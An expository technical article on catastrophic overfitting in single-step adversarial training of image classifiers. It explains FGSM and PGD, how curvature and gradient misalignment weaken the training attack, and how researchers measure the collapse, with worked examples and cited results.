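# Local linearity, curvature and gradient misalignment as explanations of catastrophic overfitting

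## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure in training neural networks to be robust, meaning that they still give the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs. It occurs mainly in single-step adversarial training, which takes relatively little computation, and researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers. A network that has become moderately robust over about twenty epochs (passes through the training images) can lose nearly all of that robustness within the next epoch. The accuracy measured during training does not reveal the loss.

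### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An image classifier maps the pixel values of an image to a score for each class. During training, a loss function combines those scores and the correct label into a single number, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, with the weights fixed. This input gradient shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel value to raise the loss, and most attacks start from it.

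An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such examples exist because networks behave too linearly. In a linear model with n input values and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every value by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. Images have many values. Each image in CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs used in most of these experiments, has 3,072.

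Researchers fix in advance how much an attacker may change an image. Usually, no pixel value may move by more than a radius epsilon (ε), often 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of a digital image. The set of all allowed changes is called the perturbation ball, though it is a cube with the original image at its centre. At each corner of the cube, every pixel value has moved by the full ε, up or down.

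Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the weights, ℓ the loss and δ the perturbation, whose entries may not exceed ε in absolute value. The inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation of each image, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. The inner problem is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), and no efficient exact method for it is known. Adversarial training therefore replaces the maximization with an attack and trains on the perturbation the attack returns.

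### Three attacks and what they cost

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, maximises a linear approximation of the loss at the input. The approximation is a sum with one term per pixel value, so FGSM can maximise each term separately by moving its pixel value by the full ε, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\big)$$

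The FGSM perturbation lies at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball unless some gradient entry is exactly zero. It is the most damaging perturbation in the ball for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. For a deep network, how strong it is depends on how accurately a linear function approximates the loss within the ball.

Random-start FGSM first shifts the image by random noise η, uniform over the ball, and takes its single step from there:

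$$\delta_{\text{RS}}=\Pi\big[\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\big]$$

The symbol α is the step size, and Π clips every entry back into the range from −ε to ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi\big[\delta_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta_t,y;\theta)\big)\big]$$

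PGD-10 means ten such steps. Because each step uses a fresh gradient, PGD can follow a loss surface that bends, which FGSM cannot.

Single-step adversarial training is used because it takes less computation than multi-step training. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per batch of images, to update the weights. Training on FGSM examples needs two, with or without the random start, and training on N-step PGD examples needs N + 1. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured 104.9 seconds per epoch with seven-step PGD and 25.4 with random-start FGSM on the same graphics card, close to the expected ratio of eight to two. They reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about six minutes with FGSM, against seventeen with PGD.

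### Why the choice of test attack matters

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a damaging perturbation within the ball. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

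Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead attacks even though damaging perturbations exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) notes that a gradient may be useless because it is too small, too noisy or points in the wrong direction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that masking can defeat gradient-based attacks without shrinking the set of adversarial perturbations.

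Single-step training invites masking, because the weights under training also determine how well the training attack works. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples by two routes. The loss may be low throughout the ball, which is real robustness. Or the loss may take a shape that a straight line fits badly, so that FGSM returns a nearly harmless perturbation and

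$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y;\theta)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta).$$

They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. Both outcomes give a low training loss, so the single-step objective does not distinguish between them. They also had evidence that the attack itself had weakened, since single-step attacks on networks trained this way produced "adversarial" images that even undefended networks classified easily.

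PGD is more reliable. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This overestimated PGD in its usual form. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* that its fixed step size or its cross-entropy loss can make it fail. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes, leaving PGD no direction to follow.

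Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, now a standard battery of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. They ran the battery on more than 50 classifiers from published papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

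### The signature of the collapse

Catastrophic overfitting is the moment in single-step adversarial training when accuracy against the training attack and accuracy against a multi-step attack diverge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single-step attack was nearly as effective as the multi-step one. Accuracy under PGD then collapsed from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

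Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, does not fall during the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With checkpoints every 25 batches, Pan found that the drop took 75 batches. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, also note that accuracy under FGSM can end up higher than clean accuracy. A working attack should make images harder to classify, so if a network does better on the attacked images, the attack has stopped working.

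Pan also shows that a weak attack can badly overestimate robustness at this point, even if it takes more than one step. Three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 measured robust accuracy at 86% and rising, while PGD-10 was breaking the same network.

Overfitting usually means that a network does well on its training data and poorly on new data, but in catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under FGSM rises on both training and test images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack, and reports the same collapse in training with a one-step attack other than FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found it in two-step PGD training, at larger radii. Robustness can return after a collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports a 200-epoch run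 of random-start FGSM training in which robustness vanished at epoch 22, returned at epoch 45 and vanished for good after about epoch 71.

### How the failure got its name

Before 2020, Mądry and colleagues had reported that FGSM training at large radii gave no robustness against PGD, and many researchers considered the method unsound. Wong and colleagues showed that models trained this way often become robust and then abruptly lose that robustness, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. They tested each variant on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a strong PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

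| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random-start FGSM, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random-start FGSM, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random-start FGSM, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy alone would not distinguish the first row from the third. Wong and colleagues therefore checked for the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images, and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. Stopping early preserved some robustness but considerably reduced clean accuracy.

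To explain the collapse, they proposed that the network becomes robust only at the perturbation values it trains on. FGSM without a random start changes each pixel value by ε, by −ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. In support, they found that PGD changed most pixel values by amounts near the boundary of the perturbation ball when attacking healthy networks, but that more of the changes lay in the interior when it attacked collapsed ones. This comparison shows where collapsed networks are vulnerable but not why they became so, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion later refuted the explanation by experiment. They also found that the random start only partly prevented the collapse. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, it raised the largest workable radius on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

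### A different problem: robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail through what Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting, which differs from catastrophic overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they trained networks with multi-step PGD for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust loss on the training images kept improving. This is ordinary overfitting, a widening gap between training and test performance under the same attack, so checks on the training set can't reveal it. Catastrophic overfitting shows up on the training set immediately if the check uses a stronger attack than training did.

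The sudden collapse and the gradual decline in robust test accuracy can also occur separately. Rice and colleagues found that random-start FGSM with a step of 10/255 eventually collapsed on their long schedule. A step of 7/255 avoided the collapse, but robust test accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw a slight decline in long runs with a penalty that prevents the collapse, and concluded that the two phenomena are distinct. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) nevertheless proposes that both happen because the network forgets features that several classes share. Its evidence for the sudden collapse is that a measure of these features was very low afterwards, which would also be true if the collapse caused the forgetting.

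### The explanation under study

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in directions that hardly affect the training loss, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network overfits to a trigger hidden in its inputs. An older and more widely held explanation is that the loss becomes strongly curved inside the perturbation ball during single-step training. The gradient at the input then no longer points towards the worst perturbation, so the training attack returns perturbations that do little damage. Training on these no longer protects against the rest of the ball, and the network loses its robustness.

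Each step of that account can be measured, but the direction of cause and effect is harder to establish. The curvature may cause the collapse, merely accompany it, or result from some earlier change in the network.

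## Why one gradient step needs a nearly linear loss

If the loss is linear throughout the perturbation ball, FGSM finds the worst perturbation with a single gradient. Otherwise, it may still find the worst perturbation, but it may also find a weaker one or even lower the loss. The outcome depends on the direction in which the loss bends and how strongly.

### The linear case

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image x. If the loss is linear inside the ball, a perturbation δ changes it by exactly gᵀδ, and the FGSM perturbation gives the largest possible change:

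$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g^\top\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1\quad\text{at}\quad\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Andriushchenko and Flammarion state the condition in terms of the gradient, which must be constant inside the ball.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ball if no entry of the gradient changes sign there, which is a weaker condition than a constant gradient. Starting from any perturbation, we can move its entries one at a time to their FGSM values without lowering the loss, so the loss at the FGSM corner is at least as high as at the starting point. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression. The loss is a curved function of the score, but the score is linear in the pixels, so every gradient entry keeps its sign.

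### How quickly the approximation fails

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the loss departs from a straight line:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. δᵀHδ is positive if the loss bends upwards along δ and negative if it bends downwards. Its absolute value is at most λ‖δ‖², where the curvature λ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of H and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. To second order, the error of the linear approximation is therefore at most ½λ‖δ‖².

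*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) gives the expansion with its factor of one half, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion omit. The omission doesn't affect their argument, which needs only the fact that the error grows with the squared length, but an error calculated from their formula will be twice the right value.

An FGSM step can be long even though it changes each pixel value very little. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM moves each of the 3,072 values by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the image as a whole moves by ε√3072, or about 1.74. Doubling ε doubles the gain that the linear approximation predicts but quadruples the second-order error. The same network can therefore be close enough to linear for FGSM at one radius but not at a larger one. Random-start FGSM takes a shorter step on average, which reduces this error.

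A simple bound connects this error to the failure of the attack. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define γ as the largest gap, anywhere in the ball, between the true loss and the linear approximation:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^\top\delta\big|$$

They prove that no perturbation δ can change the loss by more than |gᵀδ| + γ. A network with a small gradient and a small γ is therefore robust in fact, and not only against weak attacks. The same definition shows how much FGSM can miss. The loss at the worst perturbation exceeds the linear prediction there by at most γ. That prediction is no higher than the prediction at the FGSM corner, and the true loss at the FGSM corner falls short of its own prediction by at most γ. Hence

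$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})\ \le\ 2\gamma.$$

In a collapsed network the FGSM loss is low and the loss under a multi-step attack is high, so by this inequality γ must be at least half the difference. The gap between the two losses therefore implies some nonlinearity, whatever caused the collapse. So finding that a collapsed network has a strongly nonlinear loss does not show, by itself, that the nonlinearity caused the collapse.

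### A loss with one pixel

Two small examples show which kinds of curvature weaken the attack. Both use pixel changes measured in units of ε, so each change lies between −1 and 1.

Consider an image with one pixel, where changing the pixel by d changes the loss by

$$d+\tfrac12hd^2.$$

The gradient at the image is 1, so FGSM always moves to d = 1 and the linear approximation always predicts a gain of 1. The curvature is h.

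With h = −4, the loss rises to its maximum of 0.125 at d = 0.25 and then falls. FGSM overshoots the maximum and ends at a loss of −1, which makes the image easier to classify than before the attack.

With h = +4, the loss at d = 1 has risen by 3, which is the maximum over the whole ball, so FGSM is optimal. This is true even though the loss is as curved as the other one and its gradient is as unstable. The gradient, 1 + 4d, reverses inside the ball and is negative when d is below −0.25.

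Teymourian and colleagues derive the general version of this result. For a quadratic loss and a step of size α along the sign vector p = sign(g), the loss is stationary at

$$\alpha^*=-\frac{\|g\|_1}{p^\top Hp}.$$

If the loss bends upwards along the step, α* is negative, so the stationary point lies behind the image and the full step is the best one along that line. If the loss bends downwards, FGSM overshoots once ε exceeds α*, and once ε exceeds 2α* it leaves the loss lower than at the original image. In the example α* is 0.25, so a step of size 1 does both. In the formula, curvature matters only relative to the size of the gradient, so a downward bend that ruins the attack where the gradient is small may be harmless where it is large.

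### A loss with two pixels

A one-pixel attack can go wrong only by choosing the wrong direction along a line or the wrong distance. Images have many pixels, and curvature can also couple them, so that changing one pixel reverses the effect of changing another. Let the loss change by

$$a+0.1b-ab$$

when the two pixels change by a and b. The gradient at the image is (1, 0.1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to the corner (1, 1), where the linear approximation predicts a gain of 1.1. The actual gain is 0.1, because the coupling term −ab cancels most of it. At the corner (1, −1) the same term adds to the loss, and the gain is 1.9, the largest in the ball.

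Shortening the step hardly helps. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gain is never more than about 0.30, reached a little past halfway. The direction is wrong because of pixel b, whose gradient entry, 0.1 − a, turns negative as soon as a exceeds 0.1. FGSM misses this change because it uses only the gradient at the starting point. A PGD attack with steps of 0.25 starts from the same gradient but recomputes it after each step. It first moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the derivative for b is already negative, then decreases b, reaching (1, −1) after six steps in total.

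FGSM changes both pixels by the full ε, although the gradient for b is ten times smaller than the gradient for a. Leaving b unchanged would give a gain of 1, ten times what FGSM achieves. Teymourian and colleagues make the same point about images in general, that curvature most easily turns an increase in the loss into a decrease at pixels with small gradient entries.

### Four ways to measure the departure from linearity

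Researchers who study the collapse rely mostly on four quantities.

Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point η of the ball, and averages over images and points:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear and is near 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. It depends on the gradients' directions but not their lengths.

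The attack cosine is the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same image. If both perturbations lie at corners of the ball, it equals 1 − 2q, where q is the share of pixel values that the two attacks move in opposite directions. A cosine of 0 then means that they move half of the pixel values in opposite directions, as two corners chosen at random would on average.

Linear approximation error has been measured in several ways. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) measures it at the FGSM perturbation, as the gap between the true loss and the predicted value ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁. The γ of Qin and colleagues is the largest error anywhere in the ball, which takes an iterative search to find. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures the error without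 gradients. It draws two random points from the ball, picks a third on the line between them, and compares the loss there with the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the two endpoints.

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures the sharpest upward bend of the loss at the image, or the sharpest bend in either direction if one takes absolute values. The full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never compute it. They use the fact that H multiplied by a direction z is approximately the change in the gradient over a short distance s, divided by that distance:

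$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x+sz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)}{s}$$

Two gradient computations give one such product, and standard algorithms can find the eigenvalues from products alone.

### How the measures are related

Rearranging the finite-difference formula shows how the measures are related. After a small perturbation δ, the gradient is approximately g + Hδ. The part of Hδ parallel to g changes only the gradient's length, while the perpendicular part turns it. If the perpendicular part has length r, the gradient turns through an angle of about r/‖g‖. For small angles, the cosine is about 1 minus half the square of the angle.

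Teymourian and colleagues prove a precise form of this for their own measure, PertAlign, which is the cosine between the gradient that the attack uses and the gradient at the image after the attack. For a step of size α in the direction v,

$$1-\cos\ \approx\ \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp}\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where the subscript marks the part of Hv perpendicular to g. Their proof covers any direction, so the relation applies to the random points of gradient alignment as well.

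The approximation is good only for small steps. In the two-pixel example, moving a by 0.2 lowers the cosine by 0.0198, close to the 0.0196 given by the formula. Moving a by 1 lowers it by 0.33, but the formula gives 0.49. The formula is a reasonable guide to how the gradient begins to turn, but it no longer applies once a network has collapsed and its gradients are almost perpendicular.

Linear approximation error depends on the curvature itself. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that for a smooth function their version is

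$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\big|v^\top Hv\big|$$

up to higher-order terms. Here v is the line between the two random points, α is the position of the third point along it, and the Hessian is taken at that third point. For the versions that start from the gradient at the image, the factor is one half. Li and Yu also offer a bound on the error in terms of the gradient, but their proof treats the higher-order terms as negligible, and those terms are the error.

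The attack cosine changes when gradient entries change sign. The perturbation to pixel value i changes sign when the i-th entry of Hδ has the opposite sign to gᵢ and a larger magnitude, so the gradient entries with the smallest magnitudes change sign first.

### Where the measures disagree

All four measures would agree on a perfectly linear loss, except where the gradient is zero. The small examples show that on a curved loss they can disagree with each other or with whether the attack succeeds. Gains and errors in the table are in units of the loss.

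| Example | FGSM gain | Largest gain | Gradient alignment | Attack cosine | Linear error at FGSM point | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, h = −4 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| One pixel, h = +4 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | +4 |
| Two pixels | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | +1 and −1 |

The one-pixel losses have the same gradient alignment, attack cosine and linear error, although FGSM is optimal on one and counterproductive on the other. Only the sign of the curvature distinguishes them, and reporting absolute values discards it. The attack cosine misses the difference because it compares only directions, and where FGSM is counterproductive, it steps in the right direction but too far. In the two-pixel example, the gradient alignment is much higher, at 0.79, because the large gradient entry hardly ever changes sign, but FGSM still gets only about a twentieth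 of the possible gain. Averages over the thousands of pixel values in real images may well behave better, but no theorem guarantees it.

The measures also disagree when the gradient is very small, because gradient alignment compares directions and the direction of a vanishing gradient is mostly noise. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran into this when they trained with a very heavy gradient alignment penalty at ε = 26/255. The network gave the same answer for every image, with 10% accuracy. Such a function is constant and therefore linear, so the linear approximation error fell towards 0. But gradient misalignment, which is 1 minus the alignment, rose to 1, which would normally indicate a highly nonlinear loss. The opposite disagreement occurs in logistic regression, where the loss has curvature and some linear approximation error even though gradient alignment is exactly 1 and FGSM is exact.

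Measured alignment also depends on the direction of measurement. A random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so if only a few directions are strongly curved, a random probe will mostly miss them. Teymourian and colleagues give this as the reason gradient alignment is often higher than the cosine they measure along the attack. The attack cosine can be low even when the attack works, because it counts every pixel value equally, including those whose gradient entry is so small that moving them either way barely affects the loss. Tramèr and colleagues found low attack cosines even on ordinarily trained networks.

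The most direct measure of whether the attack has failed is the difference between the FGSM loss and the loss under a strong multi-step attack. The four quantities above help explain that difference but do not replace it.

### What curvature means in a ReLU network

Most of the networks in these experiments use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of the image. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses this to write the class scores around any given image exactly as a linear function, ignoring the rare images that lie on a boundary between two of the network's many linear pieces. The Hessian of the class scores is therefore zero almost everywhere, however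 irregular the network is.

The loss still has some curvature because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that, almost everywhere, the input Hessian of such a network has no negative eigenvalues and has rank at most the number of classes. Inside one piece, the loss can therefore bend only upwards and lies on or above its linear approximation, so an FGSM step that stays inside the piece must raise the loss by at least the predicted ε‖g‖₁. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) similarly concludes that FGSM always increases the loss if the step is small enough that no unit switches.

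So wherever FGSM lowers the loss of such a network, the step has crossed from one piece into another. Even within one piece, FGSM may not find the largest increase in loss. Suppose a perturbation (a, b), with each entry between −1 and 1, changes the loss by a + 0.1b + (a − b)²/2, which is convex. FGSM moves to (1, 1) and raises the loss by 1.1, as the linear approximation predicts, but moving to (1, −1) would raise it by 2.9.

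A single ReLU is enough to reproduce the one-pixel failure. Let the loss change be

$$d-2\max(d-0.25,\,0).$$

Suppose the loss rises with slope 1 until d = 0.25 and falls with slope −1 after that. The largest possible gain is 0.25, but FGSM steps to d = 1, where the loss is 0.5 lower than at the image. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so a Hessian computed at the image would show no curvature. The finite-difference formula gives zero over a distance of 0.1 but −2 over a distance of 1, because the gradient has changed from 1 to −1.

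Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure curvature over a finite distance so that the result reflects a neighbourhood of the image that is relevant to an attack. Qin and colleagues instead trained most of their networks with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, because their method requires a smooth loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that curvature is not defined for ReLU networks and that their theorem does not cover such networks, although their error measure is still easy to compute. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed experimentally that shorter perturbations have smaller linear approximation errors in ReLU networks too. When researchers say that the loss of a ReLU network has become highly curved, they mean that its gradient differs a lot between nearby linear pieces of the network. Any curvature value they report depends on the distance over which they measured it.

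### Why training may reward a weak attack

The theory so far describes when FGSM fails on a given network. Tramèr and colleagues describe a degenerate minimum at which FGSM returns nearly harmless perturbations, and this suggests why training might produce such a network.

The one-pixel example shows how this can happen. For each image, single-step training computes one perturbation and adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point only. If an update lowers the loss at the FGSM example more than on the way there, the loss bends downwards along the step, as it does with h = −4. A loss that is flat over the ball, with the same value at the unaltered image, is perfectly robust. The bent loss is vulnerable, but it is lower than the flat loss by 1 at the FGSM example, so minimising the training objective favours it. This advantage shrinks and then vanishes as training brings both losses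 close to zero, because cross-entropy can't be negative.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective by unintended means. To counter it, they added perturbations computed on other networks with fixed weights, which the network in training cannot weaken. A multi-step attack also makes the degenerate solution harder to reach, but takes more computation.

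The argument shows that a degenerate solution exists if the network is flexible enough, but not that gradient descent will find it. It also does not explain why a network should train soundly for twenty epochs and then reach that solution within one. There is also some evidence against the idea that networks reach it because its loss is lower. Pan interpolated between a running average of the weights, which was still robust, and the weights after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the path, met no barrier, and was no lower at the end. A degenerate minimum may still exist, but this result suggests that the network was not moving towards a clearly lower loss when it collapsed.

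### The explanation as a chain of claims

The explanation of the collapse by curvature combines several claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

1. **The loss bends.** During single-step training the loss becomes strongly nonlinear inside the perturbation ball, and during successful multi-step training it does not. Linear approximation error and finite-difference curvature test this.
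2. **The gradient turns.** As a result, the gradient at the image no longer resembles the gradient elsewhere in the ball. Gradient alignment tests this.
3. **The attack fails.** FGSM perturbations become much less damaging than the worst ones available. The attack cosine bears on this, and so does the loss at points along the attack direction, but the decisive comparison is between the FGSM loss and the loss under a strong attack.
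4. **Protection lapses.** Training on the weakened perturbations no longer keeps the network robust, so accuracy under PGD collapses. If accuracy under PGD fell while the training attack was still nearly optimal, this claim would be wrong.
5. **The bending comes first and is necessary.** Curvature rises before robustness falls, and training that keeps the loss close to linear does not collapse.

By the inequality above, a failed attack implies a nonlinear loss, so if an attack fails at the end of training, also finding that the loss is nonlinear adds little. But an attack can also succeed on a nonlinear loss. For example, the loss with h = +4 is strongly nonlinear, and FGSM is optimal on it.

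Curvature and the failure of the attack may also reinforce each other. Once FGSM returns nearly harmless perturbations, the network is in effect training on unaltered images, as Pan remarks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a much more curved loss after ordinary training than after adversarial training, and more curvature weakens the attack further. A small initial change could therefore grow quickly, which would fit the suddenness of the collapse. If so, most of the curvature measured afterwards could be a consequence of the failed attack. Separating cause from effect requires measurements within the epoch of the collapse, or experiments that change the curvature directly.

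Even if all five claims hold, they don't explain why the loss becomes nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) observe in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that earlier studies consistently reported a highly nonlinear loss in collapsed networks, but that none identified the cause.

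## Gradient directions measured during training

Three years before Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, researchers had found that single-step training makes a network's gradients a poor guide to its worst perturbations. The first measurements used fully trained networks, but most of the evidence that the gradient turns away from the worst perturbation when robustness disappears comes from later measurements taken across training epochs.

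### Two finished networks

Tramèr and colleagues compared two copies of Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. One was trained normally. The other was trained on batches in which single-step adversarial examples with radii up to 16/256 replaced half of the images. These examples came from a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. An attack that steps away from the correct class can leak the label, because the network may learn to recognise the perturbation that goes with each class.

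The attack cosine, gradient norm and single-step loss were measured on 1,000 test images, and the error rates on 10,000, at a radius of 16/256.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Norm of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Single-step loss as a share of multi-step loss | 19% | 7% |
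| Error under one gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under a random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error under two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The gradient norm rose from 0.10 in the ordinary network to 0.17 in the adversarially trained one, so a flat loss does not explain why the single-step attack weakened. The loss was steeper at the image, yet a step along the gradient had much less effect, so the loss must curve along that step. The network was still not robust, because a second gradient step more than doubled the error.

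The last two rows of the table give a more direct test of the gradient at the image. Both attacks move each pixel value by half the radius, compute a gradient at the new point and use the other half of the radius for a second step. The only difference is that the first move follows the gradient in one attack and is random in the other. Following the gradient worked better on the ordinary network, but the random move worked better on the adversarially trained one, so there the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. However, on a larger adversarially trained model, Inception ResNet v2, the attack that followed the gradient was still slightly stronger, with 41.6% error against 37.5%.

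Attacks transferred from other networks also show that a single gradient step can miss stronger perturbations. The strongest attack that Tramèr and colleagues transferred from a separate network to the adversarially trained Inception v3 produced 40.8% error, while a single step along Inception v3's own gradient produced 26.6%, even though an attacker with full access to the network should be able to do at least as well as one without it.

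The comparison describes only the end of training, so it can't show whether the gradients deteriorated suddenly or over many epochs. The adversarially trained network is also not a clean case of catastrophic overfitting, because half of its training images were unaltered and the attack radius varied.

### How to read the approximation ratio

The third row of the table is easy to misread. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training made the linear approximation worse, but their wording, taken literally, implies the opposite. They write that the single-step attack gets "within" 19% of the optimum loss on the ordinary network, and that this approximation ratio is 7% on the adversarially trained one. Read literally, these figures are how far the attack falls short of the optimum, so the smaller one would mean a better approximation.

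The ratio they report must be the share of a strong iterative attack's loss that FGSM reaches, so a higher ratio means a stronger FGSM attack. Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show this. The ratio was between 17% and 49% for five ordinarily trained networks and between 0% and 16% for their adversarially trained counterparts, and they conclude that adversarial training made the approximation worse for every architecture. If the ratio were the shortfall instead, FGSM would match the iterative attack on the networks with 0%. But on one of these, FGSM fooled the network on 2.2% of the images, and the same attack after a small random step fooled it on 14.8%.

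On this reading, one gradient step reached about a fifth of the available loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and about a fourteenth on the adversarially trained one. The iterative attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the true shares could be lower. Among the MNIST networks, a fully connected one had the highest ratios, and Tramèr and colleagues describe it as very close to linear. This fits the theory that FGSM works well where the loss is nearly linear.

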